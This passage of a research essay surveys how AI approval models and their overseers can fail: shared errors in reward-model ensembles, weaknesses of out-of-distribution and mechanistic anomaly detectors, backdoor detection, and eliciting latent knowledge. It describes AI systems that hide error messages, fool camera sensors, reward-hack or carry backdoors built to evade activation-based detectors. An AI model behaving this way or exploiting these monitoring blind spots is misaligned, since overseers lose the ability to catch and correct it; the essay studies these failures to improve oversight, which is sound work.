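Separate pretraining is the best-tested remedy, and it raised the success rate from 87.3% to 90% in the summary task. It also takes a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues compared runs that used the same collection of web text, so members trained by different organisations on different text might differ more.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families that judged whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false statement with probability

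p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families.

If both models accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept the same false statement. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that chance to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore usually prefer an accurate model to one unrelated to the first.

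Voting among many models also fails when they agree on a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that queried whenever the models disagreed would have caught most of the majority's errors, but it would have queried much more often.

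Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors directly, by giving models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which we can tell without a human label. But a model that has learned a wrong rule can still pass this test by applying that rule consistently. For example, a reviewer that wrongly approves the data-file deletion would answer yes to "would the overseer approve this?" and no to "would the overseer reject this?"

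They then trained a detector to find false statements among those that two models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of statement and 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, which suggests that the detector was mainly better at telling true statements from false ones in general, not at recognizing shared errors in particular.

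Developers could instead train members to fit the log while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled actions. In the coding example, one member might then learn "reject what is irreversible" and another "reject what leaves the project", and their disagreement would trigger a query about the deletion. But as in KWIK learning, flexible models can disagree about almost anything, so developers have to decide which disagreements should trigger a query.

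A related approach encourages parts of one reward model to specialise. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train a reward model with one shared component and seven specialised ones, then merge them into a single network. During reinforcement learning with a small language model, the versions that used more of the specialised components generally achieved higher quality than four-member ensembles under any of the three rules. Quality still declined after its peak, and it was measured by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The merged model outputs only one score, so there is no disagreement to trigger a query.

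### Searching less and checking from outside

Weaker optimisation is less likely to find errors that the ensemble's members share. Coste and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, their cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

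Less search also means fewer improvements, and it doesn't correct the reward model. In the example with one overrated action in 1,000, taking the best of 10 gives a 1% chance of a bad choice each time, or about ten bad choices over 1,000 decisions.

Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to measure an error its members share. Afrin and Shihab show that if this evidence is a stronger model's ratings, random errors in those ratings look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this problem. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different families, the rank correlation between the judges' ratings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

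Even with correct answers to mathematics problems, 80 pairs of candidate answers gave an upper limit on the harm from search that was too loose to rule anything out. A precise limit would take an estimated 100,000 pairs. The occasional checks that Christiano suggested can still expose a shared error if they include actions that every ensemble member approved.

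## Why new inputs can look familiar

A novelty detector could flag a bad action that every member of an ensemble approves, because it scores the input rather than the members' predictions. But an action can be new in a way that matters to the overseer and still get an ordinary novelty score.

### When the model discards the difference

Training an approval model to predict the labels in its log preserves information that helps with prediction and may discard the rest. In the coding example, the reversible actions in the log are exactly the ones that stay inside the project, so the model can predict the labels just as well if it keeps only "inside the project".

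Suppose a network measures two features, each as 1 if present and 0 if absent, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the logged actions have both features. The table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance of three actions from the log's average.

| Action | Reversible | Inside project | Distance using both features | Distance using only "inside project" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
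| Post a script to a public site | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Delete a data file that has no backup | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 |

A detector that receives both features easily flags the deletion, because the deletion has one feature without the other. Once the model has dropped the reversibility feature, the deletion looks the same as an edit, and no threshold can separate them.

Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the training objective directly encourages it in one kind of model designed to estimate its own uncertainty. The information bottleneck in Miao and colleagues' reward model probably encourages it too.

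In their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution detectors, Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it photographs of dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the network's representations of cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

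One remedy is to constrain the network to keep distant inputs apart in its representation. This helps only if the distance between the raw inputs reflects the difference that matters. A command that deletes a temporary file and one that deletes irreplaceable data may differ only in the file name.

### When foreign data get a higher likelihood

A generative model has to account for the whole input, so it is less likely to drop a feature, but its likelihoods can still be misleading. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that image models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. A detector that flags low-likelihood inputs would therefore flag the familiar photographs before the new pictures of house numbers.

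According to the paper, the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what an image shows. Pixel values vary less in the house-number pictures, and a narrow distribution inside a broad one gets a high density. Suppose the model describes each number in an image by a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which fits the training data exactly, and the foreign images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model then gives each foreign number a log-density that is on average 0.54 bits higher than for a training number. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if they were independent, a foreign image's log-density would be about 1,660 bits higher on average. Better training wouldn't help, because the model already fits the training data exactly. The paper also proves that for a simplified version of Glow, one of the models it tested, the effect persists whatever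 the parameters are.

Other researchers have pointed out that the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples. If 1,000 independent numbers each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero. The log-density there is about 721 bits above that of a typical sample, yet practically no sample comes near that point. A detector can therefore also flag inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high. Li and colleagues object that "typical" can be defined in several ways, that these definitions lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. Polina Kirichenko and others also attribute the high likelihood of some new inputs to the coupling layers in models like Glow.

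Li and colleagues argue that no improvement in density estimation would solve the problem, because the probability that an input x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also treats large negative values as novel. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly but has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

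Some detectors try to approximate the ratio by comparing the main model's likelihood with that of a second model trained on distorted images, so that statistics common to both cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested this on house numbers at different levels of brightness. With a second model trained on blurred images, the AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.995 at a fifth of it. At 1.8 times normal brightness it fell to 0.312, which means the house numbers usually looked more familiar than the photographs.

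An instruction to delete a folder named "data" is short and uses common words in a common order. A language model will therefore assign it a relatively high probability, whether or not the overseer has ever approved anything like it.

### When the deciding fact is not in the input

Suppose the agent often deletes temporary files it created, and the overseer always approves. One day the agent proposes the same command in the same folder, but a colleague has since saved a file there under the same name. If the reviewer sees only the command, the two inputs are identical, so every detector gives them the same score, regardless of the model's size or the number of ensemble members.

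If the log includes deletions of both the agent's own files and other files, the overseer's answers to this command will vary, and the reviewer will at least learn to be unsure. If it includes only deletions of the agent's own files, every answer is "approve" and the reviewer becomes confident. The missing fact is therefore most dangerous when it has not affected any of the answers in the log.

The inputs for familiar and novel actions often overlap only partly, because the text differs detectably for some novel actions but not all. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x among familiar and novel actions, and let their overlap be Σ min(p(x), q(x)). The share of novel actions that a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most one minus the overlap. If the overlap is 0.8 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar actions, it can catch at most 25% of novel ones.

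The only remedy is to give the reviewer more information, such as who created the file, when, and whether a backup exists. Developers have to know which facts could matter, and some of those facts, like what the user has agreed to, may be hard to record.

### When novelty detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper on when a detector can learn its task from familiar data alone. At test time, the detector receives familiar and novel inputs in unknown proportions and has to classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. They call detection learnable in a set of situations if a single algorithm works in all of them, meaning that as the training data grow, its error approaches the lowest that its class of rules allows.

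If the set of possible situations includes some in which familiar and novel inputs overlap, detection is provably not learnable. For example, suppose 10% of familiar actions are deletions, and half of all actions at test time are novel. In one possible world, no novel action looks like a deletion, so the best detector accepts deletions. In another, every novel action looks like a deletion, so accepting deletions gives an error rate of 50%, while flagging them gives 5%. The training data are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm can't determine which policy to adopt, however much data it has.

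Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. If there are only eight kinds of action, a long enough log will contain every familiar kind, and the detector can flag the others. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the detector will never have seen most of the familiar ones, so it has to guess which unseen inputs are familiar. The number of commands of limited length is finite, but too large for any log to cover.

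Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere, but they also prove that detection is learnable in some settings. For images, they find it learnable when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the impossibility results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require a single amount of data to be enough for every case. This suggests that more data can help, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the current log is long enough.

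### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues' main argument is that detectors that use the features or outputs of an ordinary classifier measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, not whether it comes from a different distribution. As with the dogs and cats, a novel input may match a familiar one on every feature the classifier has learned.

To estimate how much error is unavoidable, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a hard set of new classes.

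Real detectors did worse, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one model, the directions that helped most with one set of novel images made the detector worse on others, so developers would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

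The failures also occur in text. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. A threshold on uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for novel inputs that resembled the examples used to train that class. For instance, a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else", identified bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about outliers improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which a good model should still classify correctly.

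They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a measure of novelty, because it vanishes as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs still exist. This argument depends on enough familiar data determining the model's parameters, but Young's example with two regions shows that it may not.

The argument shows that these detectors have a blind spot, but it may not always be large. The estimate of unavoidable error comes from a linear classifier that uses only a network's final features, so a more flexible detector with access to earlier layers might do better. Li and colleagues also find that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would send the overseer needless queries, such as one about the requested edit in an unfamiliar programming language.

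### Checking the reasons for a prediction

Christiano has proposed a different test, mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model makes a prediction for a different reason than it did in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out.) In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A robber could also make it appear by tampering with the cameras. The image would be the same, but the model would predict it for a different reason.

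An approval model could predict approval because an action is harmless or because the agent has described it misleadingly. A mechanistic novelty detector, unlike an ordinary one, checks whether the model processes an input in an unusual way. It should accept a strange input if the model processes it normally, and flag a familiar-looking input if the model processes it unusually.

The proposed procedure has four steps.

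1. Find an explanation of why the model makes a certain prediction on the trusted training data, as a collection of separate reasons.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of training cases in which the prediction had a bad reason.
3. Consider every subset of the reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the predictions.
4. For a new input, find the subset that explains the prediction least well. If it leaves the prediction unexplained, flag the input.

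Suppose a reviewer approves things for three separate reasons, which account for 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of approvals, and ε is 1%. A subset can leave out the third reason but neither of the others, so the procedure flags only approvals that depend on the third. If there were instead a thousand reasons, each accounting for 0.1% of approvals, a subset could leave out any of them, and the procedure would flag every approval.

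A worse kind of false alarm occurs when the model does something good for a new reason. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a robber would also be an unusual reason for the diamond to remain visible. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, which is that the diamond is safe. To fake these readings, a robber has to tamper with each sensor separately. The detector could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, though this idea has not yet been worked out in detail.

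The method can also miss confidently wrong extrapolation. If the reviewer has learned to approve any action that stays inside the project, it approves deleting the data file for the same reason it approves an edit. The reviewer's usual mechanism produces the wrong answer in this case, so the method has no anomaly to detect.

### Experiments on quirky models

Nobody can yet produce the explanations the procedure requires, so the experiments use simpler statistics of a model's internal activity. Mallen and Belrose (2023), of EleutherAI, trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

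That test was probably too easy. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that all the normal prompts contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting a different name. They replaced each of the two names with a set of sixteen. They trained the detectors on the model's activations on easy questions with four of the names that replaced "Alice", then tested them on hard questions with names not used in training. For each layer, one detector computed the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted activations. Another used the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the trusted data are around a point with how sparse they are around its neighbours.

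They also tried features that are closer to the reasons for the model's answer. These features came from attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if one of the model's internal components behaved differently. The table gives the average AUROC for two models.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
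| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 43% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate.

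The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. They often identified anomalies almost perfectly in arithmetic. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, they averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, although Llama had clearly learned the anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results "discouraging" and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Trying different scores helped little, because tasks that were hard for one activation-based detector were usually hard for the others.

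On most measures, the detectors did about as well when Bob's faulty method happened to give the right answer as when it gave the wrong one. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this, since the method is unusual in both cases. If such a detector were used on an approval model, many of its flags would be for correct predictions.

### Testing which inputs depend on the same machinery

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that makes many slightly altered copies of the model and checks whether the alterations that change its behavior on a new input also change its behavior on a set of trusted inputs. The method doesn't look at activations.

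For every copy of the model, the detector records the loss, a measure of error, on each trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, it treats the original model's prediction as the correct answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. For example, if a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on four copies, a new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, and one with losses of 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. The detector flags inputs whose average correlation with the trusted set is low.

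The main tests used backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the input. Because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, Keenan and colleagues argue that it must rely mostly on combinations of parameters that can change without affecting ordinary predictions. In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. In another test, the model had been trained to disguise the backdoor's activations. The new method scored 1.00 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.91.

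On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, the method scored an average of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence, on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. These classifiers had learned their backdoors from triggers in 5% of their training images. When only 0.1% of the images contained triggers, the method scored 0.63 and the best earlier defence scored 0.59.

These are the strongest results so far, but they are for an artificial kind of anomaly. The disguised backdoor was designed to fool activation-based detectors in general, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would detect a backdoor trained to evade it specifically. The method needs more computation than a distance score, and it needs a set of trusted inputs that the model handles correctly and for the right reasons. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little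 computation, then using their method to confirm what it flags.

It probably has the same blind spot for confidently wrong extrapolation. If the reviewer approves edits and the deletion through the same "inside the project" rule, changing that rule will affect both, so their losses will be correlated.

### When detection is possible in principle

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study backdoor detection as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that labels them. A randomly chosen input then becomes the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it labels the trigger differently, but may change the labels of at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given.

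The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing the original function, they could make the original and altered functions mirror images of each other, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win by learning. It draws random inputs, sees how the function labels them, and uses those labels to predict the label of the input it is checking. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's output. Suppose the class of functions has VC dimension 10 and ε is one in 100,000. With 999 samples, each prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the chance that the samples include an altered input is also at most 1%.

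Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. For a large neural network, that dimension can be in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare changes.

A defender with limited computation can also win if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. For the class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the altered function so that the defender cannot detect the change from its description. But detection can be easier than learning. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender can check a decision tree of moderate size in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. The negative result for circuits is about the worst case, and ordinary training may not produce networks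 scrambled in this way.

In this theory, the learning defence treats a model's answer as an anomaly when it differs from what the model's answers on other inputs would lead one to expect. A reviewer that approves everything inside the project would be expected to approve the deletion, and it does, so the defence would accept that answer.

The original proposal still lacks a way to find explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls this the likely bottleneck and puts the chance that it is tractable at less than 50%. He gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In a 2026 discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former staff member David Matolcsi, an ARC researcher says that a network with a trillion parameters would need an explanation of about the same size.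 An earlier reply in that discussion lists false alarms among the most serious objections to mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC is currently running a contest to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of random networks, which have no learned behaviour to explain.

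## When the human's answer is itself wrong

The overseer's answer can be wrong, and the methods described so far don't address this. They treat that answer as correct and try to catch cases where the model doesn't know what it would be. Suppose the coding agent proposes a clean-up script that calls a shared library, and a recent change to the library makes the script erase the project's backups. The overseer would see nothing wrong with the script and approve it. A reviewer that predicts approval with 99% confidence would be right about the overseer's answer, but the script would still erase the backups. Better calibration would not help, and neither would a novelty detector if the script resembles a hundred earlier ones.

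MIRI's talk lists ambiguous inputs and hard-to-evaluate actions as separate problems. In one example, an AI system writes stories for a human grader. Copying a story can be easier than detecting the copy, because the grader may have to search many texts to find the original.

More labels don't close this gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who compares two runs of an AI system, sees only part of each, and judges each by its expected value given what they saw. It proves that if each situation always produces the same observations, standard training favours whatever looks best to that person, even with unlimited comparisons.

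One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A user who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. If the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, the empty log looks worth −0.6, so training favours hiding the error. Training favours showing it only if the user puts that chance above five in six. A reward model that outputs −0.6 for the empty log predicts the user's judgement correctly, even when the log hides a failure worth −6.

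### Two hypotheses that fit every label

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this gap using the vault with the diamond. They add a second component, the reporter, to the model that predicts the camera images. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label only scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

Two reporters fit these labels. One translates the prediction model's inferences into answers, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when someone tampers with the cameras in a way people can't detect, and the training data contain no such scenes. If people mislabel even one scene, the reporter that predicts human belief fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

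The coding reviewer can face the same choice when its log contains no mistakes and it has read enough of the library to work out that the script erases the backups.

| Action | "Approve what is harmless" | "Approve what looks harmless to the overseer" | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file, on request | approve | approve | approve |
| Post a script to a public site, unasked | reject | reject | reject |
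| Run the script that erases the backups | reject | approve | approve |

A KWIK learner that holds both hypotheses asks the overseer about the script. The overseer approves, so the learner discards the hypothesis "approve what is harmless". Before the query, it would have abstained on every harmful action that looked harmless. Now it approves all of them without asking, so the query has made it less safe.

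Allowing for noisy labels only delays this. Suppose the learner gives each of the two hypotheses a weight of one half and assumes that the overseer answers wrongly at random 5% of the time. One approval of such a script lowers the weight of "approve what is harmless" to 5%, and a second lowers it to about 0.3%. But the assumption of random error is wrong here, because anyone who doesn't know about the change to the library will make the same mistake.

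Developers could add labels that distinguish the hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person devise tampering that would fool other people and then label the result. For the reviewer, developers could hide harmful steps in scripts and label those scripts "reject". These labels would rule out "approve what looks harmless to the overseer", but not "approve unless a person checking for every trick people can think of would find harm". The second hypothesis also fits the planted cases, but it fails when an AI system uses a trick that no person would have thought of.

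### Which answer to predict

The learner in this example made no error by the definition of KWIK learning, because the true rule is whatever rule produces the labels. The overseer's labels followed the rule "approve what looks harmless", so the developers had chosen the wrong target for the learner.

The overseer's actual answers are available as labels, but they can be wrong. The model could instead predict what the overseer would conclude with unlimited time and information. That target is much closer to being correct, but nobody can supply the label when the model outputs ⊥. The KWIK limit on abstentions then no longer applies, because it assumes that the learner receives a label after every abstention.

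In an essay on Arbital, Christiano tries to find a target between these two. The agent could predict the rating Hugh would give after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities, for instance by making him care less about the real world. Hugh can also sometimes spend those few hours and provide a label. But a KWIK learner needed 185 noisy labels to estimate the approval rate for a single kind of action. At three hours each, those labels would take 555 hours, or about 14 working weeks. The extra time also helps only with harm that Hugh could discover by thinking or investigating.

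Developers could also try to infer the overseer's values from answers that rest on false beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works if the developers know what the person believes after each observation. In the installation example, they would know that the user gave the rating of −0.6 while believing there was a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. If they also know that doing nothing is worth 0, they can calculate that a hidden failure is worth −6. If they don't, values of −1 for doing nothing and 3 for a hidden failure explain the rating equally well. In some realistic cases, no amount of feedback resolves this ambiguity, and the results of choosing the wrong values can be arbitrarily bad. Developers also seldom know exactly what an overseer believes.

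### Helping the overseer answer

The most natural reply is to let the overseer consult an AI assistant before answering. If the assistant points out that the library has changed, the overseer rejects the script, and the query removes the bad hypothesis instead of the good one. This reply depends on whether assistance helps people on hard cases, particularly when the AI itself is wrong.

The best results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). A model judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and people took over the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280, a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using the human answers raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

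They then tested nine forms of assistance on the hard sentences. Only one, which showed people the model's search results and quoted evidence but not its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. Where the model's verdict was right, this assistance raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the model got wrong.

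With the evidence, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, accuracy was 90.3% when unassisted people handled the hard sentences. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its confidence made people less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit on a wider range of questions. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so sending all these questions to a person would have lowered accuracy. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. But the gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant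 5.3 points where it was wrong, so the assistance mostly led people to adopt the model's correct answers.

The results on detecting deception are the most relevant to hidden harm, and they are worse. The model's confidence predicted which of its answers were wrong no better than chance, so it couldn't be used to decide when to ask a person. Splitting each question into smaller ones for people to answer didn't help either. The model wrote smaller questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. The participants were not experts, who might have done better.

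People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched a GPT-4 model's answers online grew more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy where the model had been wrong, but not overall.

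Debate builds on that idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy on two-option questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, didn't help. The best method combined several people's answers after the debate, weighted by their confidence, and was right 65.3% of the time. This is good evidence that assistance can correct mistaken beliefs, but more than a third of the labels produced by the best method would still be wrong.

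A debater can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rewriting one side's arguments with devices such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rhetorical device probably has a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would select for effective devices in much the same way.

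Experiments that train models through debate have mostly used AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that, with an extra rebuttal in the debate, training with a weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger one, although the weakened judge still became less reliable during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

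Christiano and colleagues argue that assistance may not be enough even if the assistants are perfectly honest. A model can learn things in training that would take far more computation to explain in terms people can follow. They compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. If the assistants can't explain everything the model knows, the hypothesis "approve what looks harmless to an overseer with assistants" still fits every label but fails on whatever they couldn't explain.

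The overseer could also abstain. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out ways an answer might be wrong, and using only the labels about which people remain confident. If the overseer answers "I can't tell" about the clean-up script, the learner keeps both hypotheses. This works only if confident labels are almost never wrong. A learner that needs 10,000 examples needs an error rate well below one in 10,000. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong 25% of the time, which is 2,500 times as often as one in 10,000, though they had no critic and the questions were deliberately hard.

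### Treating "I don't know" as "do not act"

A reviewer can avoid being misled by the overseer's answer if it doesn't ask and instead blocks any action its hypotheses disagree on, though it then learns nothing. In the clean-up example, it would keep both hypotheses and never let the script run. This protection depends on the log being free of mistakes, because if the overseer had already approved one such script, the hypothesis "approve what is harmless" would no longer fit the data.

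The drawback is that the reviewer never improves. It will also block every harmless action that looks harmful, however often the agent proposes it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses a similar problem for an agent with no mentor. On each step, the agent either does nothing, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar situations give similar rewards, and acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation.

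Suppose the agent faces 1,000 steps, all equally far from anything familiar. Acting either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, and the agent can't find out which without acting. If it never acts, it may miss out on 1,000, but if it acts even once, it may lose at least 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step, compared with the best choices, falls towards zero.

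If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, they do have an algorithm whose average loss falls towards zero. It acts only in situations that are familiar enough, and stops acting where the results show that acting does harm. But it learns from the real consequences of its actions. If nobody notices that the backups are gone, the reward will not reflect that harm, and the algorithm will keep running the script.

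Doing nothing also has to be safe. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that should sometimes hold back, notes that the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools. Stopping halfway through a database move can leave both the old and new copies unusable. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to judge the whole plan before the first step, when it has the least information.

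### Allowing only what people can check

Developers could instead restrict the agent to actions that people can evaluate. They might let the coding agent edit files and run a fixed list of commands, but not run scripts that call code the overseer hasn't read. The overseer's answers would then be much more reliable, and the agent could safely go back to treating ⊥ as "ask".

The agent would also be less useful. Christiano notes that an approval-directed agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so a chess program of this kind would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. He suggests that Hugh rate smaller decisions instead, such as which lines of play the program should explore. The program could then play better than Hugh while each step remained simple enough for him to judge. But a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks harmless, and the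 deception tests by Xu and colleagues show that dividing a task can remove the question the overseer needed to ask.

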